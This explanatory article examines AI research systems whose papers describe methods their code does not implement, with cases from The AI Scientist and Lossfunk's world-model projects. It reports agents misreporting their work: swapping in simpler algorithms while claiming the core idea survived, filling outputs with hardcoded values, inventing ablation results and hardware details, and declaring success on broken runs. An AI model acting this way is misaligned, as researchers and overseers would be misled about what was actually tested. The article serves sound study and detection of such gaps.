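# When AI-written papers describe algorithms that their code does not implement

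## What it means for a paper and its code to disagree

An AI research system is software built on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It proposes a research idea, writes and runs code to test it, and writes a paper presenting the method. Many such systems study machine learning, where experiments need only a computer. A paper-code gap is a material difference between the method described in the paper and the one the code carried out. For instance, the code may lack the new component or use a simpler algorithm in its place.

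Human researchers also leave gaps between their papers and their code. AI research systems make the problem more pressing because they can write papers faster than people can read code. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each, with no human intervention during the work.

### From idea to paper

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with academic partners, shows the usual order of work. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe two versions. The simpler one starts from a small working program that people supply, and goes through these steps:

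1. **Idea.** A language model proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and discards those too close to published work.
2. **Plan.** The system sets out up to five experiments.
3. **Code.** A coding assistant edits the starting program to carry out the plan. If the program crashes, the assistant receives the error message and tries a repair, up to four times per experiment.
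4. **Runs.** Each experiment gets at most two hours.
5. **Summaries.** The system records scores, plots and observations in a journal.
6. **Paper.** The system fills in a conference template section by section, working from the journal and the plots. An automated reviewer then grades the finished PDF.

Other systems divide the work among more agents (language models that act through tools such as a file editor or a command line), but the order is much the same, and each stage works from the previous stage's output. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out that an early error can therefore spread to every section of the paper, which then looks coherent because the error is the same everywhere.

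A program can differ from its description as soon as coding begins. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among The AI Scientist's common failures. Correct implementation of the idea was also one of their criteria for choosing three of its manuscripts to submit to a workshop, which suggests that they could not take it for granted.

A paper and its code can also start to disagree during debugging. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce physics papers, reports a recurring sequence. The agent writes plausible simulation code and runs into errors or slow performance. Instead of looking for the cause, it fills the output files with correctly formatted results from a simplified formula, hardcoded values or hand-fitted curves. This step-by-step shift from the planned method to a simpler one is called implementation drift. A retry loop that checks only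 whether the program runs will accept the simpler version.

Mismatches can also arise when a system moves from running experiments to writing the paper, because the writing agent may never see the program. Meng and colleagues found that the writer in AutoResearchClaw, an open-source research system, had information about the experiments but no access to the logic of the solver, the submitted program that solves the task. It made up algorithm names and descriptions to fit the information it had. The writer in AI Scientist-v2, the later version of The AI Scientist, instead received summaries from every stage of the search and sometimes reported a score from a different run than the one whose code the system submitted.

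A gap between paper and code can also arise in the writing alone. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report on two historical texts about heredity and environment. The report presents a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other as a robustness check. The code contains no catalogue, only 21 features that the agent had scored by hand. An LLM judge (a language model that grades the work) gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code.

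A paper and its code can also come to disagree during revision. A reviewer may ask for an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component to measure what it contributes. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that the writing agent may invent the results, and that the reviewer has no reliable way to notice. Telling the agent not to invent data stopped this only when the agent also had enough correct information about the experiments.

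By default, no one observes these handovers. Tang and colleagues note that an agent that both runs experiments and reports on them can depart from its plan in ways that are hard to detect later.

### The forms a gap can take

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), which collects discrepancies between published papers and their code, gives the most careful definition. A mismatch counts only if the code does not faithfully reproduce the reported method and the difference changes the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. The code may omit a step described in the paper, include a critical component the paper doesn't mention, or do something differently from how the paper describes it.

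In AI-written papers the gap usually takes one of four forms.

- **Omission.** A component in the paper is absent from the code, or is there but never takes effect.
- **Substitution.** The code runs a different algorithm, usually a simpler one. Meng and colleagues found a paper on iterated local search whose code ran simulated annealing, a different search procedure.
- **Swapped variants.** The paper presents one version as its method and another as a rejected ablation, and the code runs the rejected one. One AutoResearchClaw paper named "GRASP Without Symbiosis" as its final method while the code ran the version with symbiosis.
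- **Different settings.** The algorithm is the right one, but the experiments did not use the stated values, and the difference is large enough to change what they tested.

A paper and its code can disagree by as little as one function call. In one of Baumgärtner and Gurevych's examples, the paper scales and shifts a network's internal signals by two learned quantities. The code adds a function call that first squeezes both quantities into the range between 0 and 1, so the model can't amplify a signal or shift it downwards.

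### An invented example: λ = 0

The following case is invented. A paper proposes a new way to train an image classifier. Ordinary training adjusts the model to make one number, the task loss, as small as possible; the task loss measures how wrong the model's answers are. The paper adds a penalty for changing the answer when an image is slightly blurred:

loss = task loss + λ × penalty

λ is a hyperparameter, a setting the researcher chooses before the run, that controls how much the penalty counts. The paper gives λ = 0.1 and reports 81.2% accuracy for the baseline (the existing method, without the penalty) and 81.7% for the new method. It attributes the half-point gain to the penalty.

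The released code includes these lines:

```python
# train.py
parser.add_argument("--lam", type=float, default=0.0)
parser.add_argument("--seed", type=int, default=0)
...
loss = task_loss + args.lam * penalty(model, images)
```

```bash
# run.sh
python train.py --seed 1    # "baseline" in the paper
python train.py --seed 2    # "new method" in the paper
```

Neither command sets `--lam`, so both runs use the default of 0. This multiplies the penalty by zero and leaves only the task loss, so the "new method" is the same as the baseline. The two runs differ only in their seed, which fixes random choices such as the order of the training images.

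A change of random seed alone can easily produce a half-point difference. Suppose the scores of repeated baseline runs have a standard deviation of 0.35 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.35, or about 0.5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs of the same program will differ by half a point or more about three times in ten.

A reader can find the mismatch only by comparing the default value with the launch commands. The paper's text gives no sign of it, since the equation is sensible and the gain is modest. The penalty also appears in `train.py`, in a line that matches the equation exactly.

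Rerunning the code does not help either. Anyone who executes `run.sh` on a matching setup gets 81.2 and 81.7 again. A more careful checker might try twenty new seeds for each condition and see the gain vanish, and would probably conclude that the penalty does not work. That would be as unfounded as concluding that it works, because no run has used the penalty. Printing λ × penalty during training would reveal the fault immediately.

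Baumgärtner and Gurevych do not count a mismatched default as a discrepancy if the user can set the paper's value through a configuration file or the command line. Under that rule, `default=0.0` alone is not enough to establish a discrepancy, because the paper and experiment would agree if the second launch command had included `--lam 0.1`. A checker therefore needs a record of what ran, and often there isn't one. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% released code but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

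### What does not count as a gap

No paper mentions everything in its code. Readers wouldn't expect a paper to say so if `train.py` added a tiny constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Meng and colleagues use an LLM judge to compare the method section with the code. They treat omitted implementation details as acceptable simplification and count a paper as misaligned only if its code implements a fundamentally different algorithm.

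A brief description also permits more than one correct program. If a paper specifies only "a penalty for changing the answer", the code can use a squared difference or an absolute one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, built a system of cooperating agents to find discrepancies, and they identify this ambiguity as a major source of false alarms. The checking agent looks for one particular implementation, fails to find it, and reports a conflict that the paper's wording does not support. Whether an omission matters also depends on the paper's subject. Liu and colleagues give the example of code that stores a model's numbers in a compact 8-bit format, which a paper about compressing models has to mention but a paper about a new network design for classification probably doesn't.

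If a paper discloses a change to its algorithm, there is no gap between the paper and its code. Had the invented paper stated that training failed at λ = 0.1 and that both reported runs used λ = 0, readers would know that the penalty was untested.

Bugs are harder to classify. Suppose λ really is 0.1, but a mistake in the penalty function blurs the images somewhat too strongly. The program still implements the method in the paper, though imperfectly, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude such bugs from their definition. But λ = 0 may also be an oversight. A workable test is whether the program that ran is still a version of the paper's method, however faulty. A program that blurs too strongly is, but one in which a bug switches the component off is not, because only the baseline remains, whether or not anyone intended this.

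Finally, a paper may report numbers that no run produced. If 81.7 appeared in no log, the result would be invented even if the code implemented the penalty correctly. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues therefore judge mismatches in data, experiments and results separately. Invented numbers may also be rarer than they look. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 AI-written submissions by hand. Of the numbers without proper support, about four in five were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. In the λ example, 81.7 would pass even this kind of tracing, because it is the score of the run that the paper wrongly labels "new method".

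### Reproducing a score and verifying a method

Reproducing a score means running the program again and getting the same number, while verifying a method requires comparing the paper's text with the code and the record of the runs to establish that the algorithm described is the one that produced the score. Reproducing the score is weak evidence about the method. Baumgärtner and Gurevych warn that generated code can run without errors and score well while implementing something fundamentally different from the paper. This happened with an AutoResearchClaw scheduling paper, where re-evaluation gave a score within 3% of the reported one.

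Verification is also harder, even with the code at hand. The best of the 22 language models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested found only 46.7% of 92 real discrepancies. Later in 2026, Liu and colleagues tested a single agent running GPT-5.4 on the same collection, and it found 58.7%. Simply dividing the search among several agents raised this to 75%, but precision, the share of reported discrepancies that were genuine, fell from 92% to 74%.

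If someone only wants a working scheduler or classifier, it matters little that the paper misdescribes the code, because the code works just as well. But people mostly read a methods paper to learn why something works, so that they can use the idea elsewhere. Readers of the invented paper might add the blur penalty to a medical imaging model, or cite the half-point gain as evidence that stable answers make for accurate ones. Another AI research system might use the paper as the starting point for its next ideas. All of them would be relying on a method that nobody has tested, and the first group to set λ above zero would believe it was replicating a known result.

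## The AI Scientist: errors its developers and outside testers found by reading the code

Much of the early record of mismatches between AI-written papers and their code comes from the developers of The AI Scientist. Their technical reports on its two versions, published in August 2024 and April 2025, both compare some of the system's papers with the code behind them. The language models in both versions are now well out of date, but these cases are still useful because the code is public and anyone can check the developers' reading of it.

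### Version 1: an upscaling layer that does not upscale

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined one paper closely. It is about diffusion models, which generate data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, using a network called the denoiser. Image generators work this way, but these experiments were tiny. Each data point was a pair of coordinates, and the model had to learn to place points so that they formed a shape such as a dinosaur.

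The AI Scientist proposed splitting the denoiser into two branches. A global branch takes the point x as it is, and a local branch takes an "upscaled" version of it. A small extra network looks at the time step t, meaning how far the denoising has got, and decides how much each branch counts:

output = w₁(t) × global(x) + w₂(t) × local(upscale(x)), where w₁(t) + w₂(t) = 1

The abstract of the resulting paper, *DualScale Diffusion*, presents the two-branch design as a way to balance global structure and local detail. Apart from the upscaling step, the developers could find nothing in the design that would direct one branch towards the overall shape and the other towards detail.

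In the code, the upscaling layer turns the two coordinates into four numbers by computing u = Ax + b, where A is a 4 × 2 matrix. The next lines pass u₁ and u₂ to the local branch, but the code never uses u₃ or u₄. Half of the layer's twelve parameters therefore have no effect. The other half define a linear map from two numbers to two numbers, which can still stretch or rotate the point, but the local branch never receives the expanded input that the design calls for. The printed code also defines a "downscale" layer that the denoiser never calls.

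This is a partial omission. The program ran two branches and a learned weighting, so it is recognizably a version of the paper's method, but the component meant to make the branches different does not have the effect the paper describes. The omission is also easy to miss. The same developers wrote that the code matches the experimental description, and they praised the paper's mathematics as precise.

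The developers checked the paper's main results against the experiment logs, and they matched exactly. On the dinosaur dataset, the KL divergence (a measure of how far the generated points are from the true distribution) fell from 0.989 to 0.862. The paper's explanation for the improvement is doubtful, because the developers suspect that the network works as a mixture of experts, an existing design in which several subnetworks share a task and a gate sets how much each contributes. If they are right, someone who borrowed the upscaling idea for another model would be copying a part that did not contribute to the improvement.

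The paper also contains invented details. It lists the hardware as V100 graphics processors, but the experiments ran on newer H100s, and the agent had no way of knowing which hardware it was using. The agent also guessed the version of PyTorch, the software library it used, without checking. Neither detail changes the algorithm, but both look as if a researcher had copied them from the machine.

The system's automated reviewer, which reads only the text of the finished PDF, recommended rejection for reasons such as limited theory and simple datasets. Lu and colleagues say it partly caught the upscaling flaw by asking for more detail on that step, but the review they print doesn't include that question.

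The developers also report faults in the system's language-modelling work. *StyleFusion* adds a component that adjusts the model's output to a style. Training this component requires style labels, but the paper doesn't say where they came from. In the code, they appear to be random and redrawn at every update, so the component has no style to learn. The developers suspect that the method may do well only because it makes the model bigger. In a few other language-modelling ideas, the code let the model see some of the text it was supposed to predict, which inflated its score.

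Lu and colleagues sensibly concluded that people should check the code by hand before trusting a result, because an incorrect implementation can be hard to catch. Their examples are credible, since the developers had no reason to invent faults in their own system. But they chose the examples for interest and not at random, so the examples don't show how often the code would fail that check. Of the 290 papers completed across all four language models and all three research topics, the 2024 report highlights ten and examines one in depth.

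### An outside test with twelve ideas

For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran version 1 of the AI Scientist with GPT-4o as the language model. Their topic was recommender systems that use less energy. They wrote a working 6,260-character program that predicts film ratings, and they supplied two seed ideas. The AI Scientist added ten more.

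Five of the twelve ideas (42%) failed because the system could not fix its coding errors, often cycling through flawed versions of the same program. This failure rate has little to do with gaps between papers and code, because the crashed experiments produced no papers. The other seven ideas ran and produced papers, which could mislead readers.

How much did the system change the program? The abstract gives an average of 8% more characters with each iteration. The table behind it shows that the 8% belongs to the first iteration alone:

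| Iteration | Average characters added |
|---|---|
| 1 | 529 |
| 2 | 118 |
| 3 | 83 |
| 4 | 66 |
| 5 | 21 |

Together, the finished programs were about 13% longer than the template, with individual increases ranging from 6% to 25%. In four of the seven projects, the coding assistant added fewer than five characters after its first attempt. The figure changed again in *AI Scientist in Practice* (Papoyan, 2025), which says the agent edits only about 8% of the source code, a different quantity from the increase in length. That write-up appears to describe the same runs, so it should not count as a second test.

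A first edit of 529 characters is roughly twenty lines, and an edit that small limits how complex a method the paper can truthfully describe. If a method section describes several interacting components and the program has grown by twenty lines, a reader has reason to check that the code contains them. The size of an edit doesn't settle whether an idea is new, because important methods can be very short, and a penalty added to a loss function may take one line. Net growth also misses rewriting, since replacing a line with another of equal length counts as zero.

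The literature search provides better evidence against the novelty claims. The AI Scientist labelled all twelve ideas novel based on keyword queries. The ideas included micro-batching, a well-known way of training on small portions of data, and e-fold cross-validation, a seed idea that the testers had taken from published work. The system did not cite the existing papers on e-fold cross-validation, though they use that exact name.

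The e-fold project also contains the clearest mismatch in the evaluation. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation splits the data into k parts, trains k times with a different part held out each time, and averages the scores. The e-fold variant saves energy by choosing a smaller number of rounds, e, while running. The AI Scientist planned to test e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2 throughout and did not rerun the k-fold baseline for comparison. The results made e-fold look better than k-fold. Beel and colleagues call this impossible because e-fold can save energy but cannot improve on the full procedure.

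Strictly, this is a mismatch between the plan and the code. Beel and colleagues do not compare the manuscript's wording with the code, so it is unclear what a reader would have believed about e. They report that four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, with discrepancies in hyperparameters and performance figures, but they do not separate the two. Seven papers from one template and one dataset would also give only a weak estimate of how often such errors occur. Still, these testers had no stake in the system, and they found the same sort of problems as its developers did. The AI Scientist's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but did not notice any of the most serious faults.

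### Version 2: a penalty on the wrong vectors

Version 2 writes its own starting program and explores many variants of an experiment in parallel. Yamada, Lange and colleagues submitted three papers it wrote to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organizers' consent (*The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025). One, on "compositional regularization", scored above the average acceptance threshold.

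Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A network that has learned from 3+4 and 7\*2 might be asked for 3\*7. The paper used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, its hidden state h. The idea was to penalize abrupt changes in that memory:

L_comp = 1/(T − 1) × Σ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖², summed over t = 1 to T − 1

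T is the number of symbols in the expression. Training minimizes the ordinary prediction error plus λ × L_comp. In the experiments, the penalty did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, and the paper presents this as a negative result.

The code instead computes the penalty from embeddings, the lists of numbers that an LSTM looks up for each symbol before reading it. The training loop stores these embeddings in a variable named `hidden_states`. The misleading name may well have led to the mistake in the text, though the developers don't say so.

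The two penalties do quite different things. The hidden state after "3+" depends on everything the network has read, so a penalty on it restrains how the memory develops. The embedding of 3 is the same in every expression. For "3+4" the code's penalty is proportional to

‖e(+) − e(3)‖² + ‖e(4) − e(+)‖²

which simply pulls the vectors for digits and operators towards each other. It has no direct influence on the LSTM's own weights. Pushed to the limit, it would make all symbols identical, and the network could no longer tell 3+4 from 7\*2.

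Yamada and colleagues call the paper's wording unclear and potentially misleading, and their annotation asks for e in place of h. That description is too mild, because the paper defines h as the hidden state and its method section mentions embeddings only when listing the network's layers, never in connection with the penalty. *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists* (2025), a critique on the blog Idle Words, reads the text the same way. Its author sees some sense in restraining the hidden state, although a state that never changed would satisfy the penalty perfectly, and finds penalizing the embeddings even harder to justify. Changing h to e would make the paper accurate, but it would then report on a different hypothesis, and the original one remains untested. The developers' other suggestion, to apply the penalty to the LSTM's hidden states as well, would have tested it for the first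 time.

The annotations don't mention a smaller discrepancy. The formula sums the squared differences across all the numbers in each vector, while the code averages them. With vectors of 64 numbers, the code's penalty is 64 times weaker than the formula's at the same λ. Anyone who reimplemented the formula with the paper's λ of 0.1 would therefore apply a much stronger penalty than the code does, though many researchers would consider this minor because adjusting λ can offset a constant factor.

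A worse problem was that the test data overlapped with the training data. According to the paper, the 200 test expressions did not appear in training, but the code draws both sets at random from the same small pool and does nothing to prevent overlap. Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times with addition and multiplication and reported an average overlap of about 57%.

Even the 57% figure looks like an underestimate. Two digits from 1 to 9 and two operators allow only 162 expressions. After 1,000 random draws, the chance that any given expression is still missing from the training set is (1 − 1/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so nearly every test question should have appeared in training. The 57% comes from counting each shared expression once and dividing by all 200 test questions, even though many of them are repeats. With all four operators, the share already seen would still be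 about 95%. The experiment therefore mostly measured how well the network remembered its training data, whatever effect the penalty had.

### What the peer reviewers could see

The workshop received 43 submissions, and reviewers knew that some might be AI-written, but not which ones. They scored the compositional regularization paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Sakana AI adds in its announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), that the organizers held no final meta-review because the team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that passed.

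All three reviewers asked why penalizing changes between successive hidden states should help with composition, which was a good question about the method as the paper described it. The reviewer who gave a 7 summarized the method as a penalty on the hidden state and praised the ablations for revealing why it fails. This reviewer could not have learned from the equation or the results that the code used embeddings instead. The only possible hint was in an appendix on embedding size.

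Other faults were visible in the paper itself. One figure shows the network with an added attention mechanism reaching 100% accuracy, well above the plain LSTM, but the two are described as similar in the text. Neither of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues had permission to print mentions this mismatch. A suspicious reader might also have wondered how 1,000 training expressions of the form 3+4 could leave many new ones for the test.

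Reviewers did notice signs of the errors in the two rejected papers. One of these papers studied how wrong labels in the training data affect calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The paper reports that temperature scaling, a standard correction applied after training, helped only a little, but the code defines temperature scaling and never uses it. One workshop reviewer complained that the paper mentions the technique without making its effect clear. A careful reader could notice that the paper gave no figures for it. The compositional regularization paper had no such visible gap because it reported plenty of results, but they were all for a different penalty from the one it described.

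Yamada and colleagues think the unused correction got into the paper because the writing stage had access to the experiment code and to the plans drawn up before coding. Both included temperature scaling, and the system did not detect that the experiment had never been run. The writing stage therefore needs information about which parts of the program ran, as well as access to the program itself.

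The other rejected paper, on recognizing crop pests in photographs, is a case of implementation drift. The plan included domain adaptation, which trains a model to work on images from a new setting. The AI Scientist wrote code for it in which one model learned from three datasets at once and a second network was trained to tell the datasets apart. That code failed, and the system settled on a version that ran without errors but trained a separate model on each dataset. The paper still discusses "multi-dataset training" and domain adaptation. One reviewer objected that the term made no sense for datasets with different numbers of classes, but another accepted it and gave the paper a 7.

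Version 2's search procedure makes this kind of retreat more likely. It marks a program that crashes as buggy, then either tries to repair it or builds on one that works. A language model does compare the working programs, but on criteria such as scores, training behaviour and plot quality. The developers believe the system would probably have chosen the domain adaptation code if that code had run.

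All three papers also misstated their settings:

| Paper | Stated | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | Dropout rate of 0.2 among those tested | 0.3 |
| Compositional regularization | λ of 0.3 and 0.7 among those tested | 0.01 |
| Label noise | 100 passes through the data | 20 or 30 |
| Label noise | Learning rate cut at passes 50 and 75 | Smooth decline (cosine schedule) |
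| Pest detection | Weight decay of 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Pest detection | 25,126 images | About 2,500 |

Most of these errors would not change a conclusion. The one about the length of training in the label noise paper might, because the paper reports that calibration gets worse as training goes on. The image count given in the paper is that of the original dataset, which the developers had cut to a tenth of its size to save time.

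### Chosen for correct code

Lu and colleagues published the project's peer-reviewed account in *Nature* in March 2026. Its list of common failures includes some "naive" ideas and code that can be wrong. Jeff Clune, a senior researcher on the project, similarly told *Scientific American* that some ideas seemed truly creative but that the system struggled with execution.

Awkwardly, the team had picked the three workshop papers partly for their correct code. The team started from about forty ideas, chose three, ran each several times and kept the best manuscript for each. Sakana AI also describes a code review to make sure that the results were reproducible, but code that applies a penalty to the wrong vectors can still give reproducible results. The team may have checked only whether the code broadly carried out the idea, and all three papers would pass that check.

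Three out of three can't be taken as the rate of such gaps in the system's ordinary output. Picking papers for correct code should make gaps rarer, while reading every line makes them more likely to be found. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Estimating a rate requires a larger set of papers and one rule for judging all of them. The audit by Meng and colleagues, which includes version 2 of the system, and FABSCORE, which covers version 1, both have these.

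The version in *Nature* has a language model criticize the code after each experiment. That may catch bugs, but it happens before the paper is written, so the model cannot check the code against the paper. Lu and colleagues also report that paper quality has risen steadily with newer language models, but they measure quality by the automated reviewer's score, which is based on the manuscript. A paper that described its penalty wrongly would not score lower as long as the description read well.

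## Lossfunk's world-model project: a planned algorithm replaced by a simpler one

The AI Scientist's pest detection paper shows the result of implementation drift. A project at the research group Lossfunk recorded its own drift as it happened, including the coding agent's reasons for changing the algorithm.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) describes four attempts to take a research idea to a finished paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, formed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the output, revised the project and outlined the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the code and the paper. All of them could read and write files in a shared project folder.

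| Attempt | Idea | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MARL-1 | Players of the card game Hanabi learn to read an unfamiliar partner's signals | Rejected |
| WM-1 | A planner searches through a world model that allows for chance | Rejected |
| WM-2 | A world model learns from what an image means instead of from its pixels | Rejected |
| AS-1 | Inconsistent answers reveal attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training | Accepted at Agents4Science 2025 |

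### What WM-1 was meant to test

A world model is a network that predicts the result of an action. A planner can use it to try out actions before taking one. In a tree search, the planner branches from the current situation to the results of each possible action, then to the results of the next actions, and compares the outcomes.

Researchers often train the world model first and the planner separately. Mittal and Lee (2024), in *Differentiable Tree Search Network*, trained the two together. Their search is differentiable, which means that the training procedure can calculate how a small change in the world model would alter the search's result:

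effect of model on planning loss = effect of search result on planning loss × effect of model on search result

A bad plan therefore leads to corrections in the world model as well as the planner. Mittal and Lee left environments with random outcomes to future work, and WM-1 was supposed to fill that gap by replacing their world model with one based on STORM, an existing design that can represent several possible outcomes of the same action.

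The idea's example was a walk across slippery ice beside a pit. Suppose reaching the far side is worth 10 points and falling in loses 100. On the short path, there is a 10% chance of slipping into the pit and a 10% chance of slipping harmlessly the other way. The path's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so a longer, safe path worth 8 is better. But the two slips cancel on average, so a model that predicts only the average outcome predicts a straight walk worth 10.

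WM-1's central claim was that joint training would make the world model most accurate about the events that matter to the planner's decisions, such as the slip into the pit, and that the planner would then choose safer paths.

Two outside researchers liked the idea but warned that it would be difficult. One, an author of a paper the idea drew on, worried about the amount of computation and about debugging. The other noticed that the proposal assumed STORM's world model could directly replace a much simpler network, and that the setup lacked a necessary component. The planning agents did not address the warnings about computation. They recommended running the experiment for six hours on one graphics processor, with a search depth of 50,000. At that depth, even a search that followed a single path would need 50,000 predictions per move. The test task, FrozenLake, is a small grid whose standard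 map has 16 squares.

### How the tree search disappeared

The first problems were ordinary bugs. The agent's rule for updating the world model's internal state was mathematically wrong, so the program tried to multiply matrices of incompatible sizes. The planner could handle only one state at a time, but the training loop passed it a batch of them. Planning for a batch also multiplied the work by the batch size. After an hour, the program had completed less than 1% of its training steps and was running into the time limits of Claude Code and Modal, the cloud service that ran the program.

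The agent could have kept the algorithm by cutting the excessive search depth, rewriting the planner to process a batch in parallel, or saving its progress and resuming after each time limit. It could also have reported that the budget was too small. Instead it treated the long running time as a bug and removed the slow part.

The agent rewrote the training script as an actor-critic method, which uses two networks and no search tree. The actor network picks actions, and it learns from the critic network's estimates of how much reward will follow. The agent justified the change by calling the new approach vastly more efficient and aligned with cutting-edge research on world models.

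Both reasons describe actor-critic methods fairly. Dreamer, an established world-model system, already trains an actor and a critic this way. But WM-1 was supposed to add tree search to that approach, so switching to the usual method removed the reason for the experiment.

The agent wrote in its log that the rewrite preserved the project's core idea of joint optimization. This was only partly true. The new program still trained some of its parts together, but it had no tree search, so no search errors could flow back into the world model. The experiment could therefore no longer test whether feeding those errors back makes the model more accurate where it matters, or whether the resulting plans are safer.

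The script was still called `train_s_dts.py`, after "stochastic differentiable tree search". The evaluation agent called the name a misnomer and described the program as a simpler "multi-shoot" planner, which apparently compares several imagined sequences of moves. The coding agent described it slightly differently, but neither description includes a tree search. The evaluation agent considered the switch technically sound and asked that the project document it openly.

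Other faults would have spoiled the experiment anyway. Both the new method and the baseline almost never fell into a hole on FrozenLake, so no method could have shown an advantage there. The agent also ran the test with only one random seed.

### Other retreats from the plan

WM-2 started from Dreamer's world model, which learns by reconstructing its input images pixel by pixel. The plan was to compare the images' embeddings instead, using CLIP, a frozen model that turns an image into numbers representing its content. A world model trained this way might keep details that matter to the task and discard the rest.

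Trehan and Chopra trace the failure to one mistake in the Dreamer baseline, after which the agent kept simplifying instead of looking for the cause. But their detailed record shows several faults, some of them independent. The original Dreamer code used the TensorFlow library, but the agent chose PyTorch and had to rewrite the whole baseline. The new decoder, which generates images, output them at 31 × 31 pixels and then at 79 × 79, instead of the required 64 × 64. The program also passed the critic a reward of zero at every step instead of the real rewards, so the critic had nothing to learn. The plan was also flawed because it relied on Dreamer learning from a fixed set of recorded frames, when Dreamer has to collect new experience as it trains.

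The new component failed because of a single call to `.detach()` in the agent's code for processing images with CLIP. The call makes PyTorch treat a value as a constant when it works out how to adjust the network, so the program could still calculate the new loss, but the loss could not change the decoder. This has the same effect as setting λ = 0 in the invented example, but it is harder to spot because the loss would look normal in the log. A checker would have to look at the gradients, which determine how the loss adjusts each part of the network.

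The baseline performed 95% below its established level, and the evaluation agent rated the implementation's fidelity "Low". Other agents were less critical. Trehan and Chopra report that the system described output with dummy rewards as successfully validating the hypothesis.

In MARL-1, the agent had to fit a complex method into one Python file. On two runs it wrote a reduced version and said so in the file's comments, calling one a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton" (a bare first version). People who read only the paper would not learn this unless the paper also reported it.

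When the coding agent wrote baselines, it also often set its own hyperparameters in the code instead of looking up the planned values. Trehan and Chopra describe the resulting settings as entirely different from the planned ones but don't list them. Changing a baseline's settings can be as serious as changing the new method, because a poorly tuned baseline can make the new method look better even when it isn't. If the paper then took its settings from the plan, it would describe a comparison that was never run.

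### What a false paper would have required

The project rejected all three attempts before the writing stage, so none of them led to a false paper. They show how a program can drift from its plan, but not how often a paper then describes the plan instead of the program.

WM-1 could have become a false paper only if the evaluation agent had missed the change or someone had ignored its warning. The agent could compare the plan with the code because both were in the project folder. An evaluator that saw only the coding agent's report would have read that the core idea was intact. Because their agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures, Trehan and Chopra recommend checking raw data and logs.

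The team would then have had to write the paper despite an uninformative result. This is somewhat plausible, because they cut the evaluation of AS-1 to two checkpoints to meet the conference deadline. On the same schedule, there would have been fewer chances to catch the problem in WM-1.

For the paper to misdescribe the code, the writing agent would also have had to describe the tree search, and it's hard to say whether it would have. In this project it tended to forget the early idea files and work from recent results, which would have made it more likely to describe the actor-critic version. But the script's name and the claim in the log about the core idea both pointed to the original plan.

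Finally, the reviewers would have had to miss the substitution. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, use the term "binding drift" for when a person approves one plan and the system runs something else. They built eight pairs of small study packages, with one clean version and one with a planted fault in each pair. Eighteen language-model judges examined the packages one at a time without the full approved plan, and flagged the faulty package in 104 of 144 reviews.

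The judges' success depended heavily on the kind of fault. When a fault left a contradiction inside the package, at least 16 of the 18 judges noticed it. Only one noticed that a required results file was missing, and only two noticed that the package didn't state how the data were split. No judge declared a faulty package clean; in most of the remaining cases, they declined to decide. Eight home-made examples can't give a general detection rate, but the pattern makes sense, since a judge has no reason to look for something it doesn't know was required.

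If a paper described tree search but its code implemented an actor-critic method, a reviewer would need to read both to have a good chance of finding the mismatch. If the writing agent had described the actor-critic method accurately, a reviewer would need the original plan to see that the system had dropped the question it set out to answer.

### An accepted paper that disclosed its change

AS-1 also departed from an existing method, but its paper disclosed this. The project studied jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. The hypothesis was that such a prompt creates a conflict between obeying and refusing, so the chatbot's answers vary when it receives the same prompt several times.

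To measure the variation, the agents turned to semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed to detect made-up answers. It measures uncertainty over meanings, so two differently worded answers with the same meaning count as one. In a simple version, a program groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates

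entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If two of five answers refuse, two comply and one hedges, the entropy is about 1.05. If all five refuse, it is 0.

Farquhar and colleagues group two answers together if each implies the other, a test called bidirectional entailment. AS-1 instead converted answers to embeddings and grouped those that were close together. This difference could matter a lot, because sentences that give opposite advice can have similar embeddings, and because the groups depend on the distance threshold.

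The abstract of the accepted paper, *The Consistency Confound*, discloses the change. It describes the method as an embedding-based implementation adapted from the entailment method and limits the conclusion to "this SE variant". Reviewers could therefore ask whether the fault lay in semantic entropy itself or in the new way of grouping answers. The stated reason for the change was that the detector had to work without access to the chatbot's internals. Reviewers could question that too, since a separate model can check entailment from the text of the answers alone.

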